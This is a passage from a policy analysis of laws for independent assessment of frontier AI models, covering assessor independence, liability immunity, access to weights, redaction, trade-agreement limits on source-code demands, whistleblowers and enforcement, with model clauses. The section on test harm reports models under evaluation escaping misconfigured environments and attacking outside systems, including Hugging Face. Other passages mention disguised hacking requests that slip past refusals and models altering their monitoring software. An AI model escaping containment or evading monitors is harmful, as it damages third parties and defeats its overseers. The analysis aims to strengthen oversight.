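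The prospect of a job with the audited company can influence an auditor as much as a fee can. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them during the previous twelve months. The digest of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. Under that ban, an auditor could sign a lenient report and start negotiating for a job a few days later. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies a twelve-month rule to auditing companies rather than individuals. They must not sell the platform other services on the matters they audit during the twelve months before or after the audit.

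Cooling-off periods reduce the number of available assessors who know how frontier companies work. The effect is small if the rule only stops assessors from auditing their own former employer. Someone who left OpenAI in January could assess Google in February but would have to wait until the following January to assess OpenAI. A ban on assessing any developer would add little protection and might keep the best-qualified people out of the profession for a year. The waiting period after an audit is harder on individuals, so the regulator or the assessor's employer may have to pay for it.

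ARI adds rotation of assessors and a cap on the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. The blueprint sensibly ties the cap to the size of the market. Under a 20% cap, an assessor with no other business would need at least five clients, so if only four developers needed assessment, no specialist firm could comply. A broad consulting company could easily meet the cap, but it might have a commercial interest in the success of AI that the cap would not measure.

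Assessors can lack independence for reasons that have little to do with money. Unless the statute guarantees access, an assessor may need a developer's goodwill to see its models. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. It would threaten an organisation built entirely on such work. Assessors and developers may also share friends, former colleagues and ideas about which dangers matter. Kalkar and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how best to manage political and ideological conflicts. Appointing teams with different backgrounds would help more than asking every assessor to declare itself neutral.

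### Too few assessors

Strict independence rules are harder to write when there are few assessors to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues say the current pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and contractors. ARI says no healthy market for IVOs exists and doubts that one will emerge, so it starts with government examiners.

Supporters of licensed IVOs often point to accounting. Fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* credits the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, professional licensing and later legislation with building the standards and oversight that investors now rely on. This precedent is encouraging, but Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, nearly 70 years after the first of these laws, because the Enron and WorldCom frauds had shown how badly existing audits could fail. A parliament should not plan on having a mature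 AI audit profession within two years.

Public money could speed up the development of AI assurance. The European policy group interface wants the EU and its member states to support assessors with competitions, grants and other funding while also building up public testing bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examines training and certification as ways to turn AI assurance into a profession. Certificates would be more useful if candidates had to find real faults. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, sometimes hidden in ordinary work so that evaluators do not know which cases are tests. An examiner could plant a known weakness in a model and see which assessors found it.

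Legislators also need to know whether capacity is growing. Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would require the head of the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence. Virginia has commissioned a study before deciding whether to license IVOs, and Connecticut is starting with a pilot of no more than five. A smaller parliament could adopt the same annual reporting requirement even if it had only one assessor, because that assessor's resignation might leave it with none.

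### Immunity and the incentive for care

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from nearly all federal and state claims for loss connected with a catastrophic risk that materialises and involves a model it had assessed, provided it had a licence when it made the assessment. Compliance auditors under section 4(c) would get no such protection, because they have no licence.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from an American statute on emergency medicines and vaccines. In essence, the person must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Even gross carelessness does not meet this test. The victim must also prove the case by "clear and convincing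 evidence". An IVO that acted consistently with its statutory obligations and official guidance has not committed wilful misconduct as a matter of law.

Procedural rules narrow the exception further. A victim cannot demand documents from the IVO until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. Until then, the victim would have to describe a deliberate wrong mainly from the redacted public report. The exception also covers only death and serious injury, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against an IVO that had knowingly certified dangerous safeguards. Section 5(o) forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the bill's enforcement provisions set a fine only for developers. An IVO that broke this rule would risk losing its licence and perhaps being prosecuted under the general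 law on false statements.

Perhaps nobody would take the work without some protection from liability. Damages for a catastrophe on the scale the bill has in mind would far exceed what a small assessor could pay, and insurers have no record of such losses to base a premium on. Even a careful assessor can be wrong. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A jury that knows a disaster happened may also think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

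The opposing argument is that an assessor who faces no liability will do less. ARI says nothing could be worse for frontier AI safety than a robust market of IVOs that are immune from liability for their own negligence. It would allow limited immunity while the government examines the same risks in parallel, then reduce it as oversight comes to depend mainly on private assessments. The government's review is a good reason for immunity, and ARI would tie the immunity to it. The FRONTIER Act makes the immunity permanent, even though it does not require the government to repeat the IVO's work.

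Both sides may expect too much of lawsuits. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $500,000 and lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance that an assessor misses a flaw leading to $1 billion of damage. The month is worth paying for because it prevents an expected loss of $1 million. An immune assessor would save nothing in damages by doing it, and a fully liable assessor with $20 million in assets would save only $20,000, because it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance of $1 billion would restore the full incentive if insurers could recognise careful testing and charge less for it, but they can't yet do so.

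The threat of losing a licence has the same limit. If the licence is worth $100 million to the assessor, protecting it justifies spending $100,000 on the extra month. The reputation argument also has this limit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after Enron to show that one fraud can destroy an auditor, but the firm approved Enron's books even though it had a great deal to lose.

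Whatever its liability rules, a statute should set a minimum amount of assessment work, provide for payment, and require officials to inspect the assessor's files. A reasonable liability clause would protect assessors who make honest mistakes despite taking reasonable care, cap damages for negligence at a level they can insure, and leave damages for recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing uncapped. The cap could rise as the insurance market develops. Because the cap would leave many victims without full compensation, the developer should remain liable for the rest under the ordinary law.

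Researchers sometimes ask for a different protection, called a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted more legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. A safe harbour could stop a developer from suing a researcher who breaks its terms of service while looking in good faith for flaws. It need not limit what victims of a catastrophe can claim, so a parliament can grant it without granting the immunity in section 5(q).

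### When the test itself causes harm

In 2026, models under evaluation reached the systems of outside companies. Some of the test environments were misconfigured, and a contractor ran some of the tests. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more opportunities for such accidents unless it also requires containment.

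The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require IVOs to contain the models they test. The Under Secretary could probably add that duty by regulation, and SB 813 requires California's agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO. Security rules for assessors mostly aim to protect a developer's secrets rather than to contain a model. A laboratory might have excellent locks, vetted staff and encrypted files, and still give the model under test a working internet connection.

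A model clause could deal with the connection directly:

> An assessor may test a frontier model's ability to attack computer systems or act autonomously only if the test environment cannot reach any outside system, or the owner of every system it can reach has agreed in writing. The assessor must check this before each test and must report any escape to the developer, [name of regulator] and the owner of each affected system within [24] hours.

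Full isolation may hide dangerous behaviour that appears only when a model can use real websites. Assessors can often simulate these websites, and where they can't, the clause allows a live test with permission. The reporting duty would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which requires a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning of it. The developer may not learn of an escape from an IVO's laboratory unless the IVO tells it.

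Whether section 5(q) would protect the IVO depends on how much damage the model does. If an escaped model destroyed $40 million of a hospital group's property and hurt nobody, the loss would be well below the bill's $1 billion threshold, and the hospitals could sue under the ordinary law. If the damage were $1.1 billion, the IVO could claim immunity. The hospitals might reply that the definition of catastrophic risk concerns the developer's use of its model, not an assessor's, and a court would have to decide. It is also unclear whether subcontractors would be immune. The bill makes them "stand in the place" of the IVO for their obligations, but it grants immunity to an IVO that holds a licence, and a subcontractor may not have one.

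If a parliament grants assessors immunity, it should not cover harm caused by running a test. The reasons for protecting an assessor's judgement do not apply to its network settings, which it can check before it starts. When a contractor runs the test, the contractor and the assessor should both be liable to an injured outsider, because the outsider cannot find out which of them left the network connection open. They can divide the cost between themselves by contract. If the developer built the faulty test environment, it should share the liability.

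### Assessors from another country

A country of five million people is unlikely to find enough specialists to examine a frontier developer, but it may not need them if it recognises assessors that another government has approved. It should still decide separately whether to accept an assessor's report. An American licence may be good evidence that an IVO knows how to test for biological risks, but it doesn't make the IVO's conclusion right for another country. The IVO would be judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it might count benefits that go mostly to Americans.

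Kalkar and colleagues argue that findings should not transfer automatically between jurisdictions, user populations or settings, because a system's risks can differ in each. This argument is weaker for facts about the model itself. If a test in California shows that a model can design a dangerous virus, the model can presumably do so in Wellington too. A regulator could accept those results and ask for further work only on local matters, such as whether the safeguards work in the national language. SB 813 encourages such reuse by directing California's agency to allow assessments prepared for similar requirements, where they meet its own.

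Neighbouring countries could also share an assessor. Three regulators with ten specialists each might struggle to cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks on their own, while a joint body of thirty could have a proper team for each risk. The founding agreement would need to settle who appoints the body's head, which country's secrecy law applies and how each member pays. Each member should decide for itself what to do with a report, since members may tolerate different levels of risk. The agreement should also let any member obtain the full report, even if the others would prefer to leave the developer alone.

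Relying on another state's licence has political risks. A foreign government could relax its standards to help its own companies, or revoke the licence of an assessor whose reports embarrassed them. It could also forbid the assessor to share what it knows abroad, much as Washington restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A recognition clause can reduce the first two risks:

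> [Name of regulator] may recognise an assessor licensed in [listed country] for the categories of risk in which it is satisfied that the assessor is competent and independent. It may withdraw recognition at any time. If the foreign licence ends, recognition continues for [six] months unless [name of regulator] withdraws it sooner.

The six months give the regulator time to find out whether the assessor lost its licence for being incompetent or for being candid. The clause should also require the assessor to report any foreign investigation, suspension or change of ownership within a few days.

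The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers only claims under American federal and state law, so a victim in New Zealand could still sue there under New Zealand law. An American IVO might therefore refuse foreign work, or ask for the same immunity as a condition of accepting it. A small country would do better to offer to cap the assessor's liability at the amount of insurance the assessor can buy, and to keep a few public specialists who can read the assessor's report critically.

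## Access to information, confidentiality and publication

An assurance statute also has to specify what the developer must show the assessor, what restrictions the developer can impose, and who can read the report.

### What each kind of access adds

In the earlier example, the developer whose model refused 48 of 50 disguised hacking requests claimed that only ten engineers use the version without the refusals.

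Documents show which rules the company set, which results it recorded and who signed the release. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a manager's habit of approving releases before the results arrive. The assessor can check both against computer logs. For example, if the logs show that thirty accounts have used the engineers' version, the claim that only ten engineers use it is false, even if the staff believe it.

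Logs cover only what people have already asked a model to do. To learn what else it could do, the assessor has to test it without its usual safeguards. If a model refuses to break into a network, the refusal does not show whether it could. If it could, the company is relying on refusals and filters for safety, and the assessor should examine those much more closely.

An assessor with access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, can test the model more deeply. It can retrain a copy to see how easily someone who stole the weights could stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and it can confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. The assessor also needs access to internal deployments, because the weights do not show which company systems the engineers' version can reach, whether that version can alter the software that monitors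 it, or who could shut it down.

Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to information about training processes and the allocation of computing power, which could expose a large undisclosed training run. They would match the depth of access to the audit's scope and the level of assurance sought, so a simple compliance audit might not need the model's weights.

### Access clauses and security protocols

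Section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives gives an IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. The clause does not mention weights, but Section 9, which stops American states from imposing their own audit rules, names models, weights, training data, source code and evaluation results among the things a state could not make developers show an assessor. A drafter could move that list into the access clause so that no developer can argue about whether "systems" includes weights.

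The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly gives auditors a weaker right of access. They can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the Act does not mention staff or systems and does not require developers to provide access promptly. A developer could therefore hand over its documents slowly and refuse all interviews with its staff.

Both texts let developers impose security protocols. For Illinois auditors and the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors, these can include on-site review and restrictions on taking notes or copying material. An auditor who checks 5,000 test results without taking notes will struggle to support any finding. IVOs get better terms, because the protocols imposed on them must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and their reports must describe any material limit on access. "Narrowly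 tailored" comes from American constitutional law, so parliaments elsewhere would do better to write "no more restrictive than necessary". The list of protected interests is too short. Assessors should also have to guard information such as instructions for making a virus, which might not be a trade secret.

In the European Union, access depends on officials deciding to evaluate a model. *Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls those information requests the foundation of enforcement. The Commission can appoint independent experts and fine a developer that refuses them access. But unlike an IVO, these experts have no standing right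 to inspect a model, so it could go unexamined for years if officials were busy or uninterested.

The EU's detailed rules are much better drafted than either American clause. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. Access can extend to every level that the developer's own employees have, so the rule covers new tools without being amended. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matter because 5,000 requests would take nearly five weeks through an interface that answered one every ten minutes.

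The same regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass them, but it also removes records that could expose a thief. A sealed log that the developer could open only with the regulator's consent would deal with both problems.

A clause that gives assessors a standing right but borrows the EU's detail might read:

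> Within [five] working days of a written request, a developer must give the assessor access to the documents, staff, logs and systems that the assessor reasonably needs. These include the model's weights, any internal deployment, and every version of the model in use, both with and without its safeguards. The assessor's access must at least equal that of the developer's safety staff. [Name of regulator] must settle any dispute within [five] working days.

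Source code is missing from this clause because trade agreements treat it differently.

### One report and its three readers

Suppose an IVO finishes a report on 1 March. It must send the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the regulator's copy. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also demand the supporting material. By 31 March the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy that describes and justifies the redactions.

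The FRONTIER Act treats compliance audits differently, and its provisions on them conflict. Section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary a redacted report on request, while section 4(f)(2)(C) requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. A developer could argue that the first rule prevails because it deals specifically with audits. Illinois gives its regulator weaker access rights. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see it, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out.

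| Reader | FRONTIER Act, IVO report | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Full report, with supporting material on request | Redacted copy under one provision, full copy under another | Redacted copy, with no explicit right to the rest |
| Public | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
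| Legislature | No duty to report the findings | No duty to report the findings | No duty to report the findings |

Members of Congress would receive anonymised yearly information on safety incidents, a yearly study of the IVO market, and a copy of any emergency order within three days. Like anyone else, they could read the published version of an assessment. A committee could demand the full text, since American freedom-of-information law does not authorise officials to withhold information from Congress. But the committee would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions hid something. Illinois legislators would get yearly incident data and recommended changes to the Act.

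A parliament can easily ask for the regulator's annual report to state, for each developer, how many serious weaknesses assessors found, how many remain uncorrected, and whether the developer refused any access. A small committee could read the assessors' full reports in private, much as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves the public with outdated findings, because the duty to publish covers the regular reports but not the supplementary ones that withdraw a finding. If the IVO withdrew its March finding in April, customers could go on relying on it until the next regular report, which might not appear until October. The developer should have to publish a notice of withdrawal within a day or two, even if redacting the reasons takes longer.

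### Redactions and freedom of information

Section 5(m) allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or privacy. The ground for risk-prevention mechanisms could justify redacting almost all of the report, because an adequacy assessment is almost entirely about those mechanisms. Illinois does not include this ground. A parliament that wants to protect such details could limit the ground to information that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

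If the Attorney General, a participating state attorney general or the Under Secretary thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and can read the full report in private. The bill does not expressly require the developer to restore text that the Under Secretary finds was improperly redacted, but a developer that did not restore it would risk a fine. Customers and journalists cannot request a review. Neither can the IVO, which is especially odd because the IVO knows what the redacted passages contain.

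Only someone who has read the redacted text can test a claim of secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem for source code, where nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and disclosure could destroy the secret. The article cites a breathalyser whose supposedly proprietary software turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably did not qualify as trade secrets.

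The EU has a fuller procedure for disputes over confidential material in proceedings that could lead to a fine. Under the European Commission's regulation, officials can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim separately by a deadline, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not respond. They can also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in doing so. The company has one week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons and at least another week's notice before disclosing anything. An assurance Act could apply these rules to published reports and let anyone request a review. To keep the workload manageable, the regulator could answer all requests about the same passage together.

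Section 5(r) exempts IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials from the American freedom-of-information law. The bill gives no reason, but the exemption is clearly needed because a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could otherwise request the full report once officials hold it. American law already protects trade secrets, but without the exemption officials would have to defend each refusal, and a court might disagree with them. Developers and assessors would probably put less in writing if they faced that risk.

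The exemption is still broader than its purpose requires, because it also covers harmless passages. Illinois exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers, which is closer to what a regulator needs. However, its exemption for employees' reports mistakenly refers to section 30, which concerns other legal duties, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower provisions.

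### How much the public should see

Most disputes about secrecy become easier to resolve if the statute separates test results from the details needed to exploit them. For example, if two of fifty test requests got past a model's refusals, publishing that result would warn customers and help intruders very little, but publishing the two requests would give intruders a working method.

Some results would still help an attacker choose a target. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) discusses phased disclosure, which could begin with information that nobody can use to game a system, such as its objectives and data sources. For an AI assessment, the developer could publish the main finding at once and the details of a weakness after fixing it. A deadline, perhaps 90 days, would prevent a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely. The regulator could extend the deadline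 for information that stays dangerous after a repair, such as a method for making a pathogen.

A capable regulator can find in a confidential review much of what a public report would reveal, but a regulator may be short of staff or reluctant to embarrass an important company, and nobody outside would know. The students who checked New York's employers could measure how few had posted audits only because the city's law required publication. An Act should therefore forbid the redaction of basic facts: the assessor's name and conflicts of interest, the period and versions covered, the overall finding, the number and severity of uncorrected weaknesses, and any refusal of access.

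### Source code and trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code, the instructions that programmers write. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that the United Kingdom has joined, bars governments from requiring source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces the limits of this ban, which protects only "mass-market" software owned by a person of another member country and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Intellectual Property Watch (2015) published the 2015 wording of the article's exceptions, the first of which covers contract terms on providing source code. None of them mentions regulators' investigations, although the agreement's general exceptions might cover some investigations.

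Neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP, so most frontier developers could not rely on Article 14.17 unless a company in a member country owned the software. The USMCA matters more for Canada and Mexico, because the United States is a party. Its Article 19.16 bans demands for source code or "the algorithm expressed in that source code" as a condition of bringing software to market, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement*. The exception, quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, is for regulators and courts conducting "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A routine yearly audit by a private firm might not qualify, since it is not obviously specific and the firm is not a regulator.

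The EU-UK agreement also has an exception for a regulator enforcing a public safety law, according to Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*. The newsletter shows that such articles can influence legislation without a formal dispute. In April 2021 the European Commission's trade department cited the agreement when it asked colleagues to narrow the draft AI Act's provisions on giving source code to independent auditors.

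These articles probably do not cover weights, which are produced by training rather than written by programmers as source code is. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, and a list of billions of numbers does not look like one. A developer could argue that the numbers express an algorithm in another form, since they determine which calculations the computer performs. That argument is weaker because the article protects only algorithms expressed in source code.

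American technology companies want to close this gap. According to the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has asked for an AI annex that would ban forced disclosure of AI systems' inner workings, including weights. CCIA (2025) argues that the existing limits on source-code disclosure have proved durable and flexible, and that other countries have since adopted similar ones. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) listed digital trade negotiations as active in October 2026 and the legal rule as unchanged. Canada and Mexico would be wise to decide what access their regulators need before they agree to an annex.

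Meanwhile, a clause can stay close to the existing exceptions:

> (1) To protect public safety, [name of regulator] may require access to a frontier model's source code for a specific examination of a named developer.
> (2) [Name of regulator] must first record why other evidence is insufficient.
> (3) [Name of regulator] may appoint an assessor in writing to examine the code on its behalf.
> (4) [Name of regulator] and any assessor must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

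If a developer must hold a current assessment before it can sell, the Act should state that assessors can complete the routine assessment without source code. Otherwise access to the code becomes a condition of sale, which the CPTPP and the USMCA forbid. A trade panel might still reject the use of a private assessor under paragraph (3). The agreement between Britain and Australia offers a further argument for allowing one, because its source-code article does not apply to information held "by or on behalf of a Party", according to the UK government. That could cover an assessor working for the regulator, but a panel might hesitate to read the words so broadly that the article had no effect.

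Amending the treaties would be more reliable. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) recommends removing the source-code articles or rewriting them to permit more kinds of audit, including audits by companies, workers and researchers. Until then, drafters can rely mostly on the other kinds of access, which usually reveal more about a model's behaviour than its code does. Domestic constitutions may also give developers rights against compelled disclosure.

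### Protecting people who report problems

Access rights are of little use if the assessor does not know what to ask for. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it has no section protecting whistleblowers. An employee who reported an incident could lose their job. The Under Secretary would also have no duty to read the report, because the bill requires review only of developers' own submissions.

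Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities or a responsible manager about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. DLA Piper notes that Illinois took these protections from California's law and that New York's RAISE Act lacks them. The Illinois protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an accountant who noticed payments for a secret training run, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

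Assessors need protection too. An IVO may refer breaches of section 5 to prosecutors, and must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Compliance auditors have no such channel, and a developer could use a confidentiality agreement to discourage them from contacting the regulator. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that companies' legal retaliation routinely puts outside auditors at risk. A short clause would cover both groups:

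> No contract or security protocol prevents a current or former worker of a developer or assessor from giving [name of regulator] information that the worker reasonably believes shows a catastrophic risk or a breach of this Act. Nobody may penalise the worker for doing so.

The clause should define "worker" to include contractors. It would also protect a junior assessor whose employer had softened a report to keep a client, but not someone who posts a model's weights online. A parliament that wants to allow disclosure to journalists should require the worker to report to the regulator first, unless the danger is immediate.

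### Secure handling in a small state

A regulator that collects developers' secrets becomes a target for thieves. If it stores a developer's model weights on a poorly guarded server, the assurance law may create a more serious risk than any the regulator detects. A small state should therefore ask for the right to inspect this material rather than to hold copies of it.

An assessor can bring its own tests to the developer's premises, run them there and leave with only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. The assessor then doesn't have to handle the secret information, but if the developer's own model writes the summary, the assessor is again relying on the company's account.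 The assessor should choose the summarising model and check a sample of its work against the originals.

Inspection leaves the regulator with little evidence if a dispute arises a year later. The FRONTIER Act requires both the developer and the IVO to keep the supporting material for at least five years, which preserves the evidence but means it must be secured in two places. For weights and other highly sensitive items, the developer could keep a sealed copy on its own premises while the regulator holds a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

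The regulator also has to protect the reports it receives. In the EU, the Commission must consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them and can end the appointment if those arrangements lapse. A small state could have an outside specialist apply the same test to its regulator before the access powers take effect. If the regulator failed, it could read full reports at the office of the developer's local representative, or in a secure room that several countries share, until it had fixed the problem.

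## What follows a bad finding: correction, penalties and orders to stop

An adverse assessment can lead to a correction, a fine or an order to stop using the model. The FRONTIER Act provides for all three, but it deals least well with the most common case, a weakness that is not yet an emergency but should be fixed by the developer within a few weeks.

### One adverse report, day by day

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March on the developer from the earlier examples. It finds that fifty disguised hacking requests are too few to test the model's refusals, and that engineers can use the version without refusals whenever they like. It recommends sending 5,000 requests and requiring a manager's approval for each use of the engineers' version. The text from the US House of Representatives sets these deadlines:

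- 1 March (day 0): the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time.
- 15 March (day 14): the developer must have told the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- 22 March (day 21): the IVO must have given the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. It has seven days from receiving the reply, so an early reply brings this date forward.
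- 31 March (day 30): the developer must have sent the Under Secretary a post-assessment report with its safety framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

The IVO first sends its opinion only to the developer, so the Under Secretary may not see a damning one for another nine days. The clause should require the IVO to send the opinion to both on the same day.

The opinion can also rest on the developer's promises. For example, the developer might promise to introduce managers' approval by December, and the IVO might consider that adequate. Nobody would have to check progress until the next regular report, which could be as late as 1 September, unless the Under Secretary ordered an earlier assessment. The clause should require a completion date for each correction and evidence from the developer when it is done.

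If the IVO decides that the engineers' version poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of that decision, without waiting for the developer's reply. Anthropic's draft federal bill also has a 72-hour limit, but it runs from the end of the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act's rule is safer because, under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator who saw the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could apparently stay silent for another five weeks.

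### What the fines cover

Section 5(p) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. It applies to a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO, give it access, obtain an extra assessment when ordered, respond to a report on time or publish it. A developer that shut its IVO out for thirty days could owe up to $30 million. A material misrepresentation or omission in the post-assessment report carries the same penalty.

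The list does not include refusing to carry out a recommended correction. The developer in the example would not break section 5 if it wrote on 15 March that it would keep its fifty requests, received a damning opinion a week later and forwarded that opinion to the Under Secretary by the end of the month. It would face a greater legal risk if it falsely promised to send 5,000.

Later regulations might fill this gap, but the bill leaves that uncertain. Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it may refer to an IVO's correction of its own work. Even if the regulations did require developers to make corrections, section 5(p) penalises breaches of listed subsections and does not mention regulations. The clearest basis for a fine is section 4, which requires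 large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and carries the same daily penalty. But a developer could be fined under section 4 for failing to make a correction only if its framework required that correction.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asks for tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The changes it lists include wider incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI that helps build other AI, but no duty to correct.

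A parliament borrowing section 5 could add one:

> (1) Within [14] days of receiving the assessor's opinion, [name of regulator] must decide which recommended corrections the developer has to make, and set a date for each.
> (2) The developer may instead take another measure that [name of regulator] accepts as equally effective.
> (3) Until the developer has made a required correction, it must not offer the affected model to new users or for new uses.

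Here the regulator makes the binding decision, as ARI's blueprint also requires, so a private assessor cannot impose an expensive correction alone. Paragraph (3) gives the developer a reason to act quickly without cutting off existing customers. ARI is stricter and would halt further development or deployment whenever there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate.

The list of penalties has two smaller omissions, the duty to keep the supporting material for five years and the duty to show it to the Under Secretary on request. The Attorney General could probably still obtain an injunction, because that power extends to all of section 5, but an injunction can't restore files the developer has destroyed.

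A fixed maximum also becomes less effective as companies grow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is $365 million. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the EU maximum is larger for any developer with a turnover above about $12 billion. But turnover is a poor basis for fining a laboratory funded mainly by investors. The laboratory in the scope example earned about $10 million and spent $1.33 billion on AI each year. Its maximum fine in the EU would be €15 million, whereas a maximum of 3% of turnover or AI spending, whichever is higher, would be about $40 million.

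The Under Secretary cannot impose any of these fines. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, has to sue for them. If the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case has to wait, and a small federal settlement could end it. A regulator that could bring its own cases would depend less on the federal Attorney General's willingness to sue.

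### The emergency order

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO. The order can be narrow. In the example, the Secretary could forbid use of the engineers' version without restricting the public model. An order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger.

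The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. An order served on 6 March, for example, can last at most 45 days, until 20 April. The developer has until 16 March to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, by 15 April at the latest.

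The Secretary can then replace the provisional order with a final one, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding for each renewal based on the facts at that time. Courts can review a final order, but until one is issued, they can hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order.

Under this timetable, a government delay could end the order against a dangerous model. If the developer asks for a hearing and the decision is not ready by 20 April, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can't then issue a final order, which requires both a decision and a provisional order still in effect, or a second provisional order, which requires materially different facts. Allowing a judge to extend the provisional order once, for perhaps ten days, would solve this problem without letting officials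 prolong the order indefinitely.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, a model could pose an imminent risk today even if the harm might not occur for ten years. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a parliament that borrows the clause should define "imminent" by when the harm could happen.

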